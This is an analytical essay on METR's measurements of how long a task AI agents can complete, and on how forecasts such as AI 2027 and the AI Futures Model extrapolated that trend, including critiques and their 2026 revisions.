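The body of the announcement is more cautiously worded than its summary. Kwa and colleagues were fairly confident only that the horizon doubles one to four times a year. They expected agents to manage a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. Using only the models from 2024 and 2025 would have made the predicted date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

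Even a tenfold error in every horizon, they calculated, would move the date by only about two years.

Stronger retellings, such as Sequoia Capital's forecast of a century of work, usually go beyond a month or drop the conditions. Naam writes that influential forecasts expect AI to complete tasks that take people years by 2027. Even at the faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's line does not reach a working year of 2,000 hours until autumn 2028, because that is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. Reaching year-long tasks in 2027 would require superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

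### METR's case for an exponential trend

METR explains on its measurements page that it uses an exponential trend because that trend fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than the two alternatives it tried in the paper. One was a linear trend, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year. The other was a hyperbolic trend, in which growth speeds up until the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date.

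A logistic trend would grow exponentially at first and then level off at some maximum. METR doesn't use one because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so small differences in the data can greatly change the estimated maximum. If horizons could never exceed 100 hours, growth at a horizon of one hour would be only 1% slower than exponential, which nobody could have detected in 2025. At 27 hours, growth would be 27% slower, which could still be hard to distinguish from noise.

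METR's answer is convincing for the data up to March 2025, but most of the faster growth came later. Anyone who extends the line has to choose which years to base it on, and that choice determines whether the horizon doubles every 196 days or every 110. METR's announcement had already mentioned reasons to think recent trends would predict the future better than those before 2024.

Some observers have also argued that the recent pace is temporary. AI companies achieved it partly by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks whose answers a computer can check. This training once used a small share of the companies' computing power, so they could increase it quickly. Once it uses a large share, they can increase it only as fast as they add computers. These observers therefore expected the seven-month pace to return in 2026 or 2027.

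METR's November results give little support to that prediction so far. AI could also keep the pace high by contributing to its own development, and Mowshowitz reports that METR thought this probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's chart, the vertical distance from three minutes to 30 minutes is the same as from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these increases are also equal steps for AI, using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks in TH1.1.

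METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide, and required only that average difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. The simpler of their two models is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, α is the AI's ability and β is a slope shared by all the AIs. The function f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty.

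To test their models, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups at a time and predicted the results for the fifth. Both models predicted better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures. The straight-line version did better than METR's published method on 11 of the 12.

This is how they found that f is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

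The best models crossed most of the flat stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of 39 minutes. The chart therefore probably exaggerates their improvement in that period compared with 2025, when the leading models were already past 30 minutes. This means the flat stretch can't explain why horizons grew so fast in 2025. If anything, the chart understates the improvement since then, although the human times for long tasks are less reliable.

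The shape of f also affects forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian raise the possibility that difficulty rises unusually steeply somewhere beyond 30 hours. If it does, the chart could show a stall even while models kept improving at the same rate.

### What a month-long task would be

METR counts work as one long task only if people can't easily divide it up, and Cotra doubts that many month-long projects qualify. Teams usually split such projects into pieces that people can work on in parallel, and projects that take years of labour nearly always have to be split this way.

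If most large software projects are collections of tasks that take a week or two, agents might not need a horizon of months to complete them. Cotra suggests that once agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project by dividing it up and keeping records, while others did the pieces. The time horizon would then be a poor measure of the size of project AI could handle.

She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people work better when they understand the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. But she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since agents cost little and can keep far more detailed records than people have the patience to keep. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

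Kwa also writes in the January note for METR that most projects that last months require collaboration, while METR's tasks involve no conversation with a person. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project if it gets the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project with no feedback. These abilities are very different, and METR's tasks can't show which one a three-year horizon would mean.

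Extending the line therefore shows more clearly when agents would reach a 167-hour time horizon than what they could do at that point. They would complete about half of a set of self-contained, checkable, month-long software tasks, if METR can find enough of them, but would not necessarily be able to do half of what a programmer's team does in a month.

### How past extrapolations turned out

The seven-month and four-month doubling times were both in circulation by spring 2025, so later results can test them. This table starts from one hour in February 2025 and counts whole months:

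| Model | Forecast at seven months per doubling | Forecast at four months per doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026 | 8 hours | 38 hours | Up to 27 hours, on TH2 |

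The seven-month trend underestimated the time horizon every time. The four-month trend was more accurate, although the people who favoured it in early 2025 had very few models to go on. Its one overestimate was on the harder suite.

Forecasts of much faster growth have done worse. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) described having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the task suite METR then used. ryan_greenblatt estimated that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

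Trends drawn from very short periods are the least reliable. In February 2026, *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days from the previous six months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would have passed 700 hours by November.

Cotra's forecasts are a useful test because she published a range and then explained why she changed her mind. On 14 January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

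Seven weeks later she thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, and it had solved four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, all very precisely specified jobs that would have taken a person weeks or months. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's by the end of the year.

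Cotra's January forecast looks better so far. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her median of 24. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December, which is still inside her original range. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra was forecasting for tasks like those in the old suite, on which METR can't measure such long horizons. She warned in March that METR might struggle to build tasks that could test her new forecast.

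The revision depended partly on a figure that was probably too high. If Opus 4.6's horizon was closer to the seven hours METR found on its private tasks, the horizon had to double fewer than two more times in ten months to reach 24 hours. A January median of 24 hours would then have seemed about right.

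## How AI 2027 and later forecasts used the trend

AI 2027 is probably the best-known forecast to use METR's trend. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading AI company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, or ability far beyond any human's, by the end of the year. A technical supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), presents the case that AI could take over programming that soon.

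The group had nearly finished the story when METR's paper came out, and its members have said that the chart did not determine their dates. The supplement therefore shows how METR's trend can support a 2027 date that the group had already reached in other ways.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when an AI company will have a superhuman coder. They define this as an AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer using 5% of the company's computing power.

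The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend from the best model of early 2025 to the time horizon they think a superhuman coder would have. The ranges in this table are 80% intervals:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon, at 80% success | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | A compromise between several METR trends |
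| Horizon a superhuman coder needs, at 80% success | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years). Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgment |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Lifland: 45%. Jurkovic: 40% | Judgment |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgment, using price trends and METR's data |
| Lead of unreleased models over public ones, which is subtracted | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgment |

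The third row gives years and months of working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Only the first row is a METR measurement. For the doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic weighed METR's seven months for the whole period since 2019 against 3.5 months for the models since 2024 and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified.

Lifland's ten-year figure includes a large allowance for the gap between tests and real work. He thought an AI would need a horizon of about six months on real tasks, timed against the best engineers. He raised this 20-fold, mainly because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects and because METR timed newcomers, who are slower than people who know the code. Jurkovic allowed much less for this gap. He noted that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when measured the same way, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before its horizon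 reached ten years.

Lifland and Jurkovic ran a simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027. Their second method starts with the date AI masters RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems, and adds time for each remaining difficulty, such as six months for working without ready-made tests. Lifland trusted this method more than the first, and it gave him a median of December 2028.

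Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028 when they also considered factors outside both methods. Three professional forecasters who took part had a combined median of 2033. None of these overall medians was 2027, although 2027 was one of the most likely single years in the simulations. A median can be later than the most likely year because some simulations end decades later.

### What happens when doublings shrink

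If every doubling takes D months, n doublings take nD months. If the first takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is:

D + 0.9D + 0.9²D + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹D = 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10D months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

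The next table shows how long each kind of growth takes from a horizon of 15 minutes. It leaves out the forecasters' other adjustments:

| Target, in working time | Doublings | Seven months each | 4.5 months each | 4.5 months at first, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 9.9 | 69 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 114 months | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 162 months | 104 months | 41 months |
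| Infinite | No limit | Never | Never | 45 months |

The assumed shape of the curve affects the forecast more than how realistic METR's tasks are. If each doubling takes less time than the last, raising the target horizon from 10 years to 1,200 years adds only four months, compared with 31 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. Lifland's 20-fold increase in the target, which allows for the difference between METR's tasks and real work, delays the superhuman coder by 19 months if the doubling time is constant but by less than five if it shrinks.

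Lifland and Jurkovic also assume that AI will speed up AI research, which adds a second source of acceleration to the simulation. In Lifland's central estimate, a superhuman coder would make research on AI methods 8.5 times as fast, and weaker AIs would provide part of that speed-up before then. They apply the speed-up even in the runs they call exponential, so those runs also rise faster than METR's straight line. It is probably the main reason Lifland's median is earlier than the table suggests.

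### Why the forecasters expect superexponential growth

Lifland and Jurkovic's empirical reason was that METR's doubling time since 2024 was half as long as since 2019. They acknowledged that this rested on few models, and by December 2025 the group no longer considered it strong evidence.

They mainly argue that long tasks rely more on general skills than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, and learning one fact does little to help with another. Going from one-month to two-month tasks takes more skill at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over between long projects, so an AI that acquires them should improve on many long tasks at once.

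They also argue that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth has to be faster than exponential at some point. Kwa accepts this as a good argument, and METR's original paper makes it too. But METR measures how often an AI succeeds, without comparing it with people. Even a superhuman AI might fail more often on longer tasks, so its horizon could be finite. Lifland and Jurkovic recognised this problem in April 2025, and Lifland has since come to think an infinite horizon is more likely.

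Neither argument shows when the acceleration should begin. Lifland guesses, from his experience of coding, that it will become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. But the formula shortens every doubling, starting with the first one after a 15-minute horizon. When he estimated the difficulty of different doublings without checking what his estimates implied for the formula, he found the formula too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

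### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the supplement and its code. They objected mainly to the superexponential curve. In the original version, the horizon would become infinite on the same date even if it started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. titotal also showed that two curves could fit METR's past data about equally well, even though one gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months.

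*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025, agrees that many curves fit the data. It argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the theory ties the speed of doubling to the length of task AI can do. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the date when the horizon becomes infinite depend only on the current doubling time and a guess about how fast that time shrinks.

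titotal also ran the simulation backwards and found that it did not match METR's past measurements or plausible estimates of how much AI had helped researchers. The cause was largely a programming error. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI making research 3.06 times as fast, when Lifland had intended 1.87 times. Correcting the error moved the median nine months later.

Other corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, had a larger combined effect. Together, all the corrections moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It still disagreed with titotal that the work was bad, arguing that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

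The median moved by more than two years, which suggests that readers should not have put much trust in the original date. But 30% is still a high probability for such an important event, and titotal did not show that the event was impossible. After the exchange, the group also believed that it should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

Titotal also complained about how the forecast spread. Members of the group shared a graph of METR's data with a steeply rising curve and pointed out that new models fell close to it. The simulation had not produced this curve. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the supplement used 10%. Lifland agreed that the curve did not represent the simulation, so new models falling close to it were not evidence that the simulation was right.

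The AI Futures Project has been frank about how much it relies on the chart. Its *Beyond The Last Horizon* says that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

### The AI Futures Model and its most sensitive number

At the end of December 2025, the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Each doubling of the time horizon now requires a certain amount of effective compute, so horizons grow more slowly if companies add computing power more slowly.

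The doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon needs compared with the one before. At 1, every doubling needs the same amount, and growth is exponential. At 0.9, the value in AI 2027, each doubling needs 10% less than the last. The new model's central value is 0.92.

In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa warns that changing this factor can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value. The effect is large even in a simple calculation. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, going from a time horizon of 15 minutes to one of ten years takes 42 months with a factor of 0.92, 73 months with a factor of 1 and 109 months with a factor of 1.05.

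Past data are little help in choosing between these values. Four doublings take 16 months with a factor of 0.92 and 18 months with a factor of 1, and METR's measurement error could easily account for a two-month difference.

The warning is one of the corrections in Kwa's note, which suggests unease about this use of METR's work. However, METR has links to the forecast through Jurkovic, who was a part-time intern there when he co-wrote the supplement and is also listed as a contributor to the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

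### How the projected line compares with later measurements

AI 2027 uses time horizons at an 80% success rate, while most headlines about new models give the 50% horizon. People have confused the two since the beginning. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, posted a graph of 50% horizons labelled as 80%, and corrected it when titotal pointed out the mistake.

The table compares both kinds of horizon with the supplement's central growth rates. The projections start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, with horizons of one hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. They leave out any speed-up from AI research by AI. The last 80% figure is a rough estimate based on the ratio between earlier models' horizons:

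| Model | Success rate | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Doublings that shrink by 10% | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 50% | 2.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 80% | 38 minutes | 38 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 50% | 6.3 hours | 7.7 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 80% | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours | A little over 1 hour |
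| Best public models, November 2026 | 50% | 25 hours | 63 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026 | 80% | 6.3 hours | 16 hours | About 3 to 7 hours (estimate) |

In February 2026, progress was well ahead of both projections at 50% success and behind both at 80%. Citing Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours as proof that AI 2027 was on schedule therefore uses the wrong success rate. But the 80% result is sensitive to failures on short tasks. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have been more than two hours, slightly ahead of both projections.

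By November, the results at both success rates were close to what a constant doubling time would produce and far below what shrinking ones would. This is some evidence against superexponential growth from the start, though METR had by then moved to harder tasks, which probably makes recent growth look slower. The results provide little evidence about whether growth will speed up at horizons of weeks or months, where Lifland thinks a speed-up will matter most.

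The projections also assume that the tests measure the right thing. Naam calculates that AI 2027's line is 111 times OpenAI's horizon on its own research tasks, at 80% success. Lifland had already allowed for a 20-fold gap by setting his target at ten years, so the comparison weakens his simulation less than it weakens the reading of the line as a forecast of real work.

After GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a doubling time of 135 days (4.4 months) for 2025, almost exactly what Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed. His August 2025 update was therefore roughly in line with AI 2027's starting pace, although it lowered expectations of a sudden leap that year.

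Later evidence from Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, suggested faster progress on some tasks. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, 50% horizons seemed to be about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, whereas the author had expected them to be four times longer. On typical tasks inside AI companies, they seemed to be a third to half as long as on METR's suite. Because these differences are so large, forecasters have to decide which kind of task matters before they can estimate how close AI is to a given horizon.

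### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project also compares the whole AI 2027 scenario with what has actually happened, using benchmarks and measures such as computing power and company revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

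The group's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The dates in this table are not all directly comparable, because the people and milestones differ:

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, first simulation | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | Lifland, overall view | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland's assumptions, corrected simulation | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
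| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's change in April. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, is usually more bullish than Lifland, so comparing one's old date with the other's new one can suggest a change of mind that never happened. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that recent news articles had made substantial errors about their forecasts. To reduce the confusion, the group made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default on its website instead of Lifland's.

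In August 2026 the group stopped relying mainly on METR's chart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a way to forecast the automated coder. They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth.

They added AI company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. A simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

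An automated coder's uplift is easier to specify than its time horizon, but harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study had found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. The employees' estimates need caution because METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their own speed. Kokotajlo put some weight on both the employees' estimates and the earlier study.

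### The November 2026 revision

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. By their definition, this milestone is reached when a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

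The forecasters' most important evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. By the forecasters' calculation, that is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

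The simple extrapolations in the November update all use measures other than METR's time-horizon trend. One extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgment and gives July or September 2027. Another uses the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated and gives late 2027. A third uses reported uplift and gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November, the median was February 2027.

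These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's study. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The forecasters took this as a sign that the model was wrong and began looking for the reason. The mismatch could also mean that the estimate of 1.7 is too high.

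Outsiders have little chance of checking that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. 凤凰网 reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave a pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz says that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its earlier pace.

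If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the total means that AI alone makes progress 1.24 to 2.6 times as fast. The low end is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026. The high end would put AI research even further ahead of the scenario than the forecasters estimated.
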